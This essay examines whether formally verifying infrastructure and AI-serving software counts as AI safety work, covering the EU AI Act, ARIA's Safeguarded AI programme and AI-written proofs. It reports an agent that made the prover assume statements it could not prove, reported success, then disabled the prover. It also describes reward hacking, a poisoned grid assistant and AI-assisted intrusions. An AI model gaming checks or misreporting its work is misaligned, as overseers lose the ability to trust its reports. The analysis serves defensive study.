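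AI-assisted cyberattacks are well within this scope. Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's November 2025 report that an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. They discuss protecting infrastructure under "societal resilience", separately from the technical safeguards that developers build into models. Their example closest to formal verification is TRACTOR, a DARPA project to translate programs from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. They also mention that the UK AI Security Institute has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 for projects that safeguard societal systems.

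Their glossary defines "defensive technologies" as those that reduce the risks of another technology without modifying it. A verified firewall fits this category if it stops an AI-driven attack, even though the firewall itself isn't AI.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the label "AI security" instead of "AI safety", and it covers both protecting AI systems and how AI changes cybersecurity in general. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts to identify and rank priorities. Research on generating secure code came fifth in importance, and formal verification of security properties came ninth.

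The ninth priority endorses infrastructure work less than its name suggests, because it concerns mechanisms that provably prevent an AI system from doing something dangerous, such as sending out data without permission. One member of the team co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that this recommendation could expand its market. The techniques for containing an AI system do overlap with those for keeping attackers out. The seL4 kernel confined hostile software to one compartment of a helicopter's computer, and a similar compartment could hold an AI agent.

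### The line in European law

Researchers can work with a vague boundary, but manufacturers need to know whether a law applies to their products. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, can influence physical or virtual environments.

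The important word is "infers", since all useful software produces outputs from inputs. According to the Act's preamble, the definition should not cover systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined only by people. The water tank controller is such a system, since a person chose its only rule. The metro's control software is much more complicated, but people wrote its rules too, and a program's complexity or danger doesn't make it AI under this definition.

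In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on borderline cases. A neural network with fixed weights still counts, because the Act defines an AI system as one that "may" adapt, so it doesn't have to keep learning once it is in use. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, simple statistical predictions, and some programs that rely on classical rules of thumb, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula.

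However, the guidelines include some systems that reason from human-encoded knowledge, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis. The legal definition of AI therefore covers a few hand-built programs, though not ordinary control software, and does not quite match the distinction between classical software and learned behaviour.

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity, among other uses. It therefore sets requirements for AI used in infrastructure, but it does not define the rest of the infrastructure's software as AI. High-risk systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, so the conventional software around a model can matter legally even though it would not be an AI system by itself.

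### Four tests

These definitions, maps and laws disagree largely because they ask different questions. Four of the questions can serve as tests for a verification project.

By the object test, verification work counts as AI safety if the thing verified is an AI system or part of one. This follows the AI Act and the rule Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used to exclude papers that were not mainly about AI. A major advantage is that an outsider can apply the test without knowing anyone's motives.

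It is hard to decide what counts as part of an AI system. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a tool that many companies use to connect their applications to AI models. The attackers inserted malicious code into the tool and did not need to tamper with any model. It seems reasonable to count such software as a part. But a model also depends on an operating system, a building and a power supply, and if all of those count, the test excludes hardly anything. One workable limit is to include only software whose failure could change what the model computes, or who can use or copy it.

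A project passes the harm test if it reduces harm that AI causes or enables, either by improving the AI or by protecting its potential victims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by its aim, but effects should be tested separately because a project with that aim can fail and one with a different aim can still reduce harm.

A correct proof protects infrastructure against an attacker who uses AI only if the attacker is likely to exploit the kind of flaw the proof rules out and has no equally easy alternative. For example, a verified firewall may not make a water supply any safer if the utility leaves the factory password on a remote-access system that bypasses it.

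By the method test, a project counts as AI safety work if it yields methods that people will use to assure AI systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh trace the formal verification of AI to the formal verification of software and hardware. About a tenth of the papers they reviewed presented theoretical algorithms with proofs, typically from a verification perspective.

Hendrycks and colleagues expected software safety methods not to generalise to machine learning, just as methods for electromechanical equipment had not generalised to software. A network has no separate modules that engineers can check one at a time, and a short patch cannot remove all its errors. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also called for better certification of a network's resistance to adversarial inputs, which requires a kind of proof. This suggests considering each method separately, since some may transfer while others don't.

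Some authors go further and treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose methods include identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this would exclude theoretical work on power-seeking agents and proposals for licensing powerful models. If they are right, using these methods supports a project's claim to be AI safety work, but a project that doesn't use them may still qualify for other reasons.

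Under the motive test, work counts as AI safety if people do it because of AI and would not otherwise do it. The first condition reflects the words "aimed at" and the rule about stated motives in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. The second is necessary because anyone can add a sentence about AI to a grant application. It matters especially to funders, since paying for work that would have happened anyway achieves nothing.

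*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* shows how hard the second half can be to judge. Its introduction justifies verifying ordinary software partly by citing a cyber-espionage campaign against government agencies, banks and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. But the introduction also says that AI amplifies existing cyber risks rather than replacing them. If so, banks and chemical manufacturers already had a reason to want verified software, and AI has strengthened it. A project passes the motive test if the work would not have been done without the extra risk from AI.

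### Five cases

Five projects show how the tests work in practice. One is the control software of Paris metro line 14 as it was in 1998. The others are illustrative:

- A water utility fears AI-driven attacks and installs a firewall with a proof that only permitted commands can reach its pumps.
- Developers write a library for encrypting messages between phones and prove that the code follows its specification.
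- Developers build a server for running language models and prove that it computes exactly the function defined by a model's weights and does not leak the weights.
- Engineers train a small neural network to tell an aircraft which way to turn to avoid another one, and prove that its advice stays within safe limits in a stated set of situations.

| Project | Object: is it AI or part of AI? | Harm: does it reduce harm from AI? | Method: will AI assurance use its methods? | Motive: does it happen only because of AI? |
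|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro signalling, 1998 | No | No | Indirectly, through later work | No |
| Water utility's firewall | No | Yes, if attackers have no easier way in | Unlikely, if it uses standard tools | Yes, if AI-driven attacks decided the matter |
| Messaging library | No | Somewhat, as a side effect | Only if the project develops new methods | Usually not |
| Language model server | Yes, as a part | Partly: errors, theft and tampering, but not harmful answers | Yes, for the software around models | The server does; the proof may not |
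| Neural collision avoidance | Yes | Yes, by excluding some of the network's errors | Yes | Yes, though aircraft need safety evidence in any case |

The firewall and the language model server get nearly opposite results on the object and harm tests, because the object test depends on what the proof is about and the harm test depends on who benefits from it. The firewall contains no AI but may protect a city from attackers who use AI. The server is part of an AI system, but its proof does not constrain what the model has learned to say. If the model answers a question with a recipe for a poison, a correct server will deliver that recipe unchanged.

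The firewall may also pass the harm test but fail the method test. A utility that installs a good product verified with well-known proof techniques may prevent real damage without teaching researchers anything, just as a nurse who gives vaccinations contributes to public health without doing immunology. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field in terms of research projects, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dropped papers with no lessons beyond one application. The firewall could therefore count as AI safety work without counting as AI safety research.

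For the messaging library, the harm and motive tests conflict. Bengio and colleagues report that in a DARPA competition one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had put into real software. Removing flaws from a widely used library leaves fewer for attackers with such tools to exploit. It also leaves fewer for human spies, though, and people wanted secure messaging long before language models could find bugs.

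The answer can also depend on who funds the work. Suppose a programme such as the UK's Safeguarded AI pays for the library to find out whether language models can write large proofs cheaply. The project then happens because of AI, and it may produce methods that AI assurance can use. But the finished library could be identical to one that a privacy charity had paid for. People who judge by the code and people who judge by the grant will then disagree about whether it is AI safety work, even though they have the same facts right.

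Metro signalling partly passes the method test and fails the others. Line 14 was early evidence that proof could work on an industrial scale, and later researchers built on that tradition. But if such a distant contribution were enough, Turing's 1949 paper on checking programs would also be AI safety work, and so would much of mathematical logic. The method test is only useful if it requires a specific method and a specific use in assuring AI. Metro signalling does not meet that stricter requirement, so it passes none of the tests.

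The motive test is ambiguous for the server. The server exists because of AI in the sense that nobody would build a server for language models if there were none. But a company might pay for the proof only to protect a profitable product from crashes and complaints, without considering theft, tampering or dangerous errors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition requires the aim to be reducing harm, so commercial reliability would not be enough.

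The collision-avoidance network does best on all four tests, but it fits the narrow definition poorly. Its worst failure, a mid-air collision, would not threaten humanity. It is also outside Bengio and colleagues' scope, because a network that only gives steering advice is not general-purpose AI. The tests measure how closely a project is connected with AI, not how much is at stake. A verified firewall fails the object test outright, yet at a large enough water utility it might protect more people than the network does.

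## What is the case for counting it as AI safety work?

The case rests mainly on the harm test. If AI enables many more people to attack water and power companies, software that withstands those attacks reduces harm from AI. Supporters call the goal societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to come through attacks and failures without serious damage. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of the British Safeguarded AI programme, said that "part of protecting the public from AI risks is hardening critical cyber systems".

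Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

- AI is increasing the number of people who can carry out serious cyberattacks.
- Attacks on critical software are one of the main ways AI could cause large-scale harm.
- Defenders can't find and patch flaws fast enough to keep up.
- Proof removes whole classes of flaw, while tools that find individual flaws help attackers too.
- Operators can install verified software in the places where it matters most.

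If all five claims are true, verifying infrastructure software reduces harm from AI, and it meets Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition whenever it is done for that purpose. The evidence is good for the growth in attackers but much thinner for the claims about patching and installation.

### More people who can attack

ARIA opens its May 2026 call for proposals by describing software flaws that AI models found early that year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. The same model found several flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take complete control of the computer.

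These results show that a model can do work that used to require rare expertise, but not that more people are attacking. Anthropic ran the searches with its own models to find flaws so that developers could fix them. An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, reach a vulnerable machine and do damage there.

But AI helps with those steps too. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) list reconnaissance, deceiving staff, adapting exploits and coordinating multi-stage attacks in *SoK*, a survey from Australia's national science agency. They expect attacks to become cheaper, the pool of attackers to grow and defenders to have less time to respond. AI did most of the work of the intrusions in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which suggests that these changes have already begun.

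### From broken software to large harm

Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires. Dalrymple points out that many of these connections now run over the internet, where strangers can try to access them. Thapa and colleagues add that operators designed their defences for separate networks and for events that happen at human speed. Organisations that look independent may also share software or suppliers, so one flaw can expose many of them at once.

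The usual figures on the cost of cybercrime are weaker evidence than they look. ARIA cites a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020, double the figure for 2015, and extends the trend to £10 trillion by 2025 in what it calls a naive projection. The 2020 figure predates AI tools that could help much with an attack. It also adds up a vast number of thefts and frauds across the world, which are a different kind of harm from a city losing its water supply.

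Cyberattack is not the only route from AI to large harm. A British government statement of October 2026 mentioned cyber and biological threats together, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The package that followed gave an extra £120 million to the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models, and £100 million to a new biosecurity laboratory. This fits the modest premise that attacks on software are one of the main routes. Someone who accepts only the narrow definition of AI safety would still want to know how a blackout leads to a permanent catastrophe.

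AI can also endanger infrastructure without anyone exploiting a flaw in conventional code. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity company whose engineers consult an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes about the grid. An attacker tampers with one of those sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an engineer who is short of time and overloaded with alarms accepts it. This could happen even if all the conventional software in the control room were correct. As operators adopt more AI, verifying conventional software may therefore prevent a smaller share of possible failures.

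### Can patching keep up?

ARIA describes computer security today as an expensive contest in which defenders repair flaws one at a time. The OpenBSD flaw lasted 27 years in a system known for its security, so other respected programs probably contain old flaws too. A model can now search for them quickly.

Someone has to write, test and distribute a fix for each flaw that a model reports. Mozilla has paid staff who can do this for Firefox. Many other widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who may receive reports faster than they can deal with them.

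None of this measures how quickly developers fix the flaws that models find, so it is only indirect evidence that patching falls behind. Some flaws are more serious than others, but defenders can't reliably fix only the dangerous ones, because they often can't tell beforehand which ones attackers will use.

Thapa and colleagues describe infrastructure operators who must run their systems continuously, have few opportunities to test a change, and depend on old equipment and on products that only the vendor can alter. A power company may therefore stay exposed for months after a patch appears, while attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes.

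The problem may be temporary. Old programs contain a finite number of flaws, and models that can find them may soon be able to repair them reliably too. But people are also using these models to write new code quickly, and ARIA argues that the ability to produce software has outrun the ability to check it. If that continues, new flaws will replace the old ones. The premise about patching is plausible, but it is partly a forecast that models will improve more slowly at repairing software than at finding its flaws.

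### Why proof might favour the defender

An AI model that can find bugs in a mail server is useful to whoever runs it first, whether that is a developer who wants to repair them or a criminal who wants to break in. The developers have to repair every serious bug, because a criminal needs only one usable chain of them. ARIA attributes this imbalance to how people build software today. An attacker succeeds by finding an input that makes a program do something its designers did not intend. If a proof shows that the program always meets its specification, and the specification excludes everything harmful, no such input exists, however good the attacker's model is.

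Suppose outsiders can reach 100 of a company's programs, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance that none of them has one is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If better bug-finding halves the risk in every program, the chance rises to $0.995^{100}$, or about 60%. Verifying 50 of the programs perfectly and leaving the other 50 unchanged gives $0.99^{50}$, which is also about 60%. So proof has no great advantage over better bug-finding when the company verifies only half of the programs an attacker can reach.

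Verification helps much more at a choke point. If all outside traffic has to pass through a single verified gateway that admits only legitimate commands, an outsider can't send malformed messages to the 100 programs behind it, even if those programs have flaws. This protection depends on the gateway's specification being right and on there being no other way in. In its call, ARIA asks for this kind of component, one that sits on a boundary between trusted and untrusted systems or protects many others.

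Proof can still help attackers as well as defenders. Trying to verify seL4 exposed 144 defects, which was harmless because the kernel was still under development. Trying to verify software already running in power stations would produce a list of defects that attackers would want. Verifying new code avoids this problem. ARIA also requires its teams to publish their specifications and proofs for outsiders to inspect, but attackers can read them too and see what they leave out.

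Attackers may also bypass the proof by targeting the compiler or the processor beneath the verified software. ARIA expects AI to make such attacks easier. It wants to extend proofs down to the hardware, but admits that researchers often lack the mathematical descriptions this requires. Manufacturers usually specify a processor's instructions in documents several hundred pages long, and people discover ambiguities in them when two versions of the processor behave differently. The premise about proof therefore holds for flaws in the layers that someone has modelled, and the HACMS helicopter is the best evidence that proofs about those layers can be enough to stop skilled attackers.

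### Getting verified parts into old systems

Installation is the weakest part of the argument, because most infrastructure runs on old software that nobody designed to be verified. Like the HACMS teams, ARIA would leave the old system in place and add verified components around it, such as remote-access gateways and software for checking identities and encrypting messages.

One of its illustrative targets concerns WireGuard, a widely used method for creating encrypted tunnels between computers. Many organisations use these tunnels as their network's outer defence. WireGuard encrypts the traffic, and researchers have already verified important parts of its protocol. But a separate program, the control plane, controls which devices may connect to each other, distributes the keys and cuts off devices that have lost permission. A proof would show that a device can discover and reach another only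 if the access policy allows it, and that this stays true whenever a device is enrolled, a key changes or permission is withdrawn. This is an invariant, like the tank's level staying below 95.

The same example shows the assumptions behind a retrofit. The proof would treat the system that issues identities as a trusted input, so it would still hold if a clerk enrolled an impostor. Somebody also has to write the access policy, which for a water company's firewall means listing every command the pumps legitimately need, including those that engineers use only in emergencies. If the list is too short, the firewall could block the command that prevents a flood. ARIA plans to involve infrastructure operators because their practical knowledge is essential to getting specifications right.

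Operators must then agree to install the component. Thapa and colleagues mention safety-critical timing, which makes any added device that causes delay unwelcome, and a shortage of testing windows, which already slows patching. But once a gateway is installed, the operator has less need to rush each patch to the machines behind it. ARIA treats adoption as the programme's ultimate test. If a team does nothing to deploy or sell its verified system within 12 months of finishing, the agency may reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the code.

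### Attacks that need no flaw in the software

Even perfect installation would not prevent many attacks. ARIA limits its argument to "pure cyber" attacks, in which the attacker only sends data to a machine and exploits how its code behaves. This excludes tricking an employee, exploiting a badly configured system, corrupting a supplier's product, and measuring physical signals such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

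The estimate is rough because it applies the share from two industry reports on breaches, by Google Cloud and Verizon, to the Commission's cost figures. This assumes that technical attacks cost about as much on average as the others. ARIA concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. On the Commission's 2020 figure, technical attacks cost £1.5 trillion to £2 trillion, so saving a trillion would mean preventing between half and two-thirds of them. No existing programme comes close to installing verified software on that scale.

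Attackers can also switch methods. Suppose 35 of every 100 successful attacks are technical and proof stops them all. If half of those attackers succeed through phishing instead (sending fraudulent messages to get passwords), the total falls by only 17 or 18. AI also makes phishing cheaper, so the number of remaining attacks will not stay the same. ARIA replies that closing the technical route would let defenders concentrate on the others and make attacks more expensive overall. That is plausible, but it supports a smaller benefit than the trillion.

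In one respect, though, the 30–40% figure understates what proof can do, because it covers only how attackers get in. Verified software can also limit what they do afterwards. In the second HACMS test, attackers who already controlled one compartment could not reach the flight controls. The WireGuard target covers a similar case, in which an attacker has taken over one legitimate device and tries to move from there to others. With such protection, an intruder who phished someone in the accounts department would not necessarily gain access to the pumps.

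These premises support the conclusion that verified software reduces harm from AI if it sits at a point attackers must pass through, its specification covers what the operator needs, and the operator has closed the easier ways in. A funder has to check these conditions for each project, because a project described as "verified" and "critical infrastructure" may not meet any of them.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

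The Safeguarded AI programme is a good test case because the same agency, ARIA, with much the same staff and a total budget of £59 million, moved from verifying what AI does to verifying the software that AI might attack. The original plan, in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. "Gatekeepers" would let an AI system's output through only if it came with a proof of safety. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only this way. When ARIA (2024) announced its first call for proposals, worth £3.5 million, its chief executive, Ilan Gur, said that success would "materially change how we think about AI safety".

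The plan had three parts. Mathematicians would develop languages for describing the world and what counts as safe in it. One non-profit would receive £18 million for the machine learning. Other teams would apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Building gatekeepers was clearly AI safety work, since ARIA's (2025) call for machine learning proposals described them as AI "specifically designed to identify and mitigate the safety risks of other AI agents".

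In November 2025 the agency cancelled the machine learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple recalls in the interview that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit evaluator, supported this. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. A colleague asked why they didn't stop at once, and Gur agreed that they should. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead.

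The only reason Dalrymple gives in that interview is the pace of AI. ARIA's revised plan of May 2026 adds another, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. On the applications, a programme page says the agency had thought that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, but the speed of progress had proved this wrong.

The political reason matters more to whether verification counts as AI safety work. A gatekeeper protects the public only from AI whose owners agree to use one. If anyone can download a model that finds security flaws, an attacker will run it without a gatekeeper. A verified firewall works the same way whichever model the attacker uses, and it doesn't require a treaty. Neither reason is evidence that gatekeepers would fail technically.

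Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director. The agency dropped a planned second round of projects in energy, health care and similar fields, and concentrated its demonstrations on cybersecurity.

The new plan needs AI systems to do a great deal of specification and proof work, and ARIA acknowledges that how much they can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The old plan was partly meant to remove that dependence. ARIA lists as an open question whether to assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Someone who regards loss of control as the central danger could reasonably say that the programme now leaves that problem largely to others.

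### The call of May 2026

ARIA's £20 million call was for teams of two to four people who would use AI to build security software and prove its main properties. ARIA planned to fund three to six of these "blue teams" with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. One independent "red team" would receive £2 million to £3 million to attack everything they built.

Work proceeds in cycles of eight weeks:

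- For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and verifies it against a stated specification and a description of the attacker. The red team can watch throughout.
- In the seventh week, the red team tries to break the component and reports every attempt, with enough detail to repeat any that succeeded.
- In the eighth week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on its next target with the agency.

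The attacks are meant to find faults in the specifications and assumptions, which the proofs can't reveal. One week is short for a determined attack on an unfamiliar system, though being able to observe the previous six weeks should help the red team. The short cycles let the agency raise its targets as AI improves. Each team can spend an average of up to £200,000 per cycle on computing.

The call fits the motive test well. ARIA chose its targets for a world where AI makes attackers more numerous and skilled, and it told applicants that a proposal without AI at its centre was unlikely to succeed. The agency presents the whole effort as an experiment. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay that accompanied the call, asks whether these methods are ready for a project on the scale of Y2K, when organisations worldwide corrected software that stored years as two digits.

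By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects. It describes them only in general terms, from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Eight projects at the lowest planned amount would use up the £20 million and leave nothing for the red team, so the awards must be smaller than planned or the budget larger. In November ARIA was still accepting proposals, which it now reviews every quarter. The first cycle was due to start in September, so there has been little time for results.

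The programme also still funds work much closer to AI. ARIA lists 22 theory projects under the part that develops mathematical tools. One at the University of Oxford aims to produce formal certificates for AI agents, another concerns the verification of neural networks, and a third is called "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". Whether Safeguarded AI is still an AI safety programme therefore depends on which grants one looks at.

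### Software that AI systems run on

The case is more direct for classical software that is part of an AI system. A company that offers a language model needs software to load the weights, divide the calculation among many processors, keep customers' conversations apart and return the answers. An intruder who controlled this software could steal or alter the weights, read private conversations or change what the model tells people. ARIA included this kind of software among the targets of its call.

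Faults in infrastructure software can undermine other safety work. Suppose evaluators test a model thoroughly and conclude that it refuses dangerous requests. Their result applies to the public service only if the service runs the same model and computes the same function. It no longer applies if someone alters the weights afterwards, and it may not apply if a faster version of the serving software has a subtle bug. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and may be able to train away its refusals.

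Donaldson and his collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university, have begun a project called Keystone that addresses part of this problem. It uses AI and proof assistants to build verified software, particularly for serving language models. The work is difficult partly because models run on graphics processors, where thousands of threads execute the same function at once. If two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it and nothing fixes their order, the result can depend on chance. For example, two threads may each try to add 5 to a total of 10. If both read the 10 before either writes its answer, the total becomes 15 instead of 20.

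Donaldson spent years on an earlier tool, GPUVerify, that tried to prove automatically that a program has no such "data races". He focused on one kind of bug because proving everything about a program was out of reach for a small team, but a program without data races can still compute the wrong thing every time. Keystone has the much more ambitious goal of proving that the software computes the model's function. Donaldson took it on because he found the language models of late 2025 unexpectedly good at formal proof. He describes the project as a way to find out how much of what formal methods have long promised is achievable in practice.

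Protecting the weights also involves hardware. Some processors have a sealed area where a program can use secret data without exposing it to the rest of the machine, or even to its administrator. Another proposal is a tamper-resistant device built only to hold weights. Both seem good candidates for formal verification because each is fairly small, its central requirement is easy to write down (the weights never leave in readable form), and one mistake could defeat its purpose.

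Verifying permission systems for AI agents has perhaps the strongest claim to count as AI safety work. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by reading files or sending payments. A permission system is ordinary software that decides whether each action is allowed. Amazon's verified authorization engine does a similar job for people and programs. If a company lets an agent prepare payments but requires a person to release them, engineers could prove that no sequence of requests from the agent releases money without a person's approval.

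Such a proof doesn't depend on why the agent sends a request. It holds whether the model has made a mistake, has read a document in which an attacker planted instructions, or is pursuing a goal of its own. It therefore reduces one risk from misaligned AI, which even the narrow definition covers. It can't show that a permitted action is harmless. For example, an agent could prepare a payment to a fraudster, and a busy manager could approve it.

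The programs that check proofs deserve similar attention. ARIA expects AI systems that search for proofs to find any weakness in a checker, because getting it to accept a false statement is often easier than finding a real proof. Dalrymple also sees a use for strong checkers in training. Models sometimes learn to "reward hack", or get a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. A checker that requires a proof covering every case is much harder to fool. He hopes AI companies will train models on the programme's open-source tools, which would also make those models more capable.

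### How security experts ranked it

*AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, comes closest to a collective opinion on how much this work matters. The team held structured interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, then refined the results at a workshop. Participants scored each area for importance and cost-effectiveness, and specialists wrote the detailed sections afterwards.

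Formal verification's ninth place for importance put it behind several areas that it could support:

| Area | Rank for importance |
|---|---|
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 3 |
| Protected hardware for running models | 4 |
| Generating more secure code | 5 |
| Tamper-proof device for weights | 8 |
| Formal verification of security properties | 9 |

The top two places went to a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage, and to sharing information about incidents. Formal verification was not in the top six for cost-effectiveness. Participants favoured cheaper steps, such as a library of trusted resources, standards for red-teaming and plans for responding to incidents. This is consistent with their having in mind how expensive proofs have been in the past. Little more than 20 people were consulted, so the difference between eighth and tenth place means very little.

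The team declared considerable interests. Three members, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security audits to AI companies. Two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop, and red-teaming standards then ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Everett Smith is the member whose company, Watertight AI, could profit from the recommendation on formal verification. He did his part of the work while employed by RAND, an American research institute. RAND gave independent reviewers the full list of interests and asked them to check whether the method favoured anyone.

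There is little reason to think that commercial bias pushed formal verification up the list, because Irregular, which was in the better position to influence the scores, is in the business of testing systems rather than proving things about them. Formal verification's place among the ten most important areas suggests that security specialists take it seriously as protection against AI agents that misbehave. Their scores are no evidence for the resilience argument, because they were not ranking proofs about infrastructure software, such as the software that controls water pumps.

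## Has AI made proofs cheap enough to protect real infrastructure?

Formal verification can protect a country's power and water only if somebody can afford to verify enough of the software. That used to look unlikely, since verifying the seL4 kernel took about half a person-day for each line of code. In 2026 AI agents wrote far more proof than people ever had, some of it for a few dollars per line of code. Cost is no longer the main obstacle to verifying a small component with a clear specification. But the new proofs cover little of the software that controls pumps and substations, and people still have to decide what to prove.

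### How the loop works

In AI-assisted verification, a language model writes specifications or proofs, and a conventional program accepts or rejects them. With the water tank controller, for example, an engineer might want to prove that the level is never exactly 97.

1. The engineer gives the language model the four rules that describe the tank, and the statement to prove.
2. The language model tries induction on the statement itself. The checker rejects this and reports the step that fails, in which a level of 98 drains by one unit.
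3. The language model uses the error message to try a stronger claim, that the level always stays below 95.
4. The checker confirms that the level starts below 95, that no step can raise it to 95, and that a level below 95 is never 97. It accepts the proof, and the loop ends.

A hard proof may take many more rounds. The engineer doesn't have to read any of the attempts, even the successful one, because the checker examines every inference. Donaldson points out that proofs and invariants are hard to find but easy to check, so a bad guess only wastes time. Kleppmann considers proofs one of the best uses for language models for the same reason. The engineer must still read the four rules and the statement. If the real sensor is less accurate than the fourth rule assumes, the checker will still accept the proof.

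Retrying is only safe with a sound checker. Suppose 5% of a language model's attempts are right. A hundred independent attempts then have a 99.4% chance of including a right one, and a sound checker lets no wrong one through. A weaker check, such as a set of tests, might pass 1% of the wrong attempts. If a share $p$ of attempts is right and the check passes a share $q$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

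$$\frac{(1-p)\,q}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

With $p$ at 5% and $q$ at 1%, 16% of the answers that pass are wrong. On a harder task, where only one attempt in a thousand is right, 91% are wrong. An agent that retries until something passes will therefore return mostly wrong answers to hard problems, unless the check is very strong.

Agents can also make a proof pass by changing what the prover checks. When Philipp had agents write and verify security software in the language SPARK, one of them could not prove some statements about an encryption module, so it inserted commands that made the prover assume them and then reported success. Philipp noticed and banned those commands, but the agent later switched off the prover for whole sections of code. He couldn't ban that too, because code that communicates with the network has a legitimate need to have the prover switched off.

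*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes a tool called comparator, which compares what an agent proved with what it was asked to prove and is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. Keles notes that people now discuss whether a language model could have exploited a bug in Lean's proof-checking kernel. Kleppmann thinks it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past such a kernel. Philipp's experience suggests that the more immediate danger is an agent that tampers with the statement or its assumptions.

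### From fuzz tests to theorems

The largest set of AI-written proofs comes from a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software with random inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 360 times the length of the seL4 proof in 2015.

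Nobody had written formal specifications for most of these libraries, so the team used the existing tests instead. A fuzz harness is a short program that passes random bytes to a library. For a compression library, it might compress the bytes, decompress the result, and deliberately crash if the output differs from the original. A fuzzer runs the harness over and over with new inputs and reports any crash. As *Pre-QED* (2026) explains, the method treats the harness itself as the definition of correct behaviour. If $P$ is the compiled program that contains both the harness and the library, each theorem has roughly this form:

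$$\text{for every input } b \text{ smaller than 64 MB, } P(b) \text{ exits normally}$$

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "normally" rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers put into their own code). A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. For the compression harness, the theorem also implies that decompression always recovers the original data, because otherwise the harness would crash.

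*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. A person could hardly read that much, and *Pre-QED* confirms that nobody has to read it.

While trying to prove the theorems, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing (testing with random inputs) had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET. Some were logical errors. Others let an input overflow the memory set aside for it, including one in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. These libraries had already been fuzzed heavily, so the bugs are good evidence that proof adds something to testing. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published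 standard. This is a stronger result than showing that the code doesn't crash, because the standard defines what the output should be.

The theorems have important limits:

- They cover 239 entry points, or about two per library. A library may have hundreds of functions that its harnesses never call.
- They concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use. The same source code can behave differently elsewhere. In C, for example, the byte 200 usually counts as 200 on RISC-V but as −56 on an ordinary PC, so code that uses it as a position in a table could be safe on one machine and read outside the table on the other.
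- They cover only programs with a single thread, so they can't rule out data races.
- They are only as strong as the harness. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would pass the compression test.

*Pre-QED* questions whether fuzz harnesses are a good fit for verification, since they were written to reach as much code as possible with random data, not to describe everything a library should do. But the harnesses already existed and were written by people who knew the libraries, so 123 libraries could be verified without first writing a specification for each. *Pre-QED* also aims to reduce the number of tokens, the units of text that language model users pay for, and to reuse proofs about code that several programs share.

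### Signal's encryption

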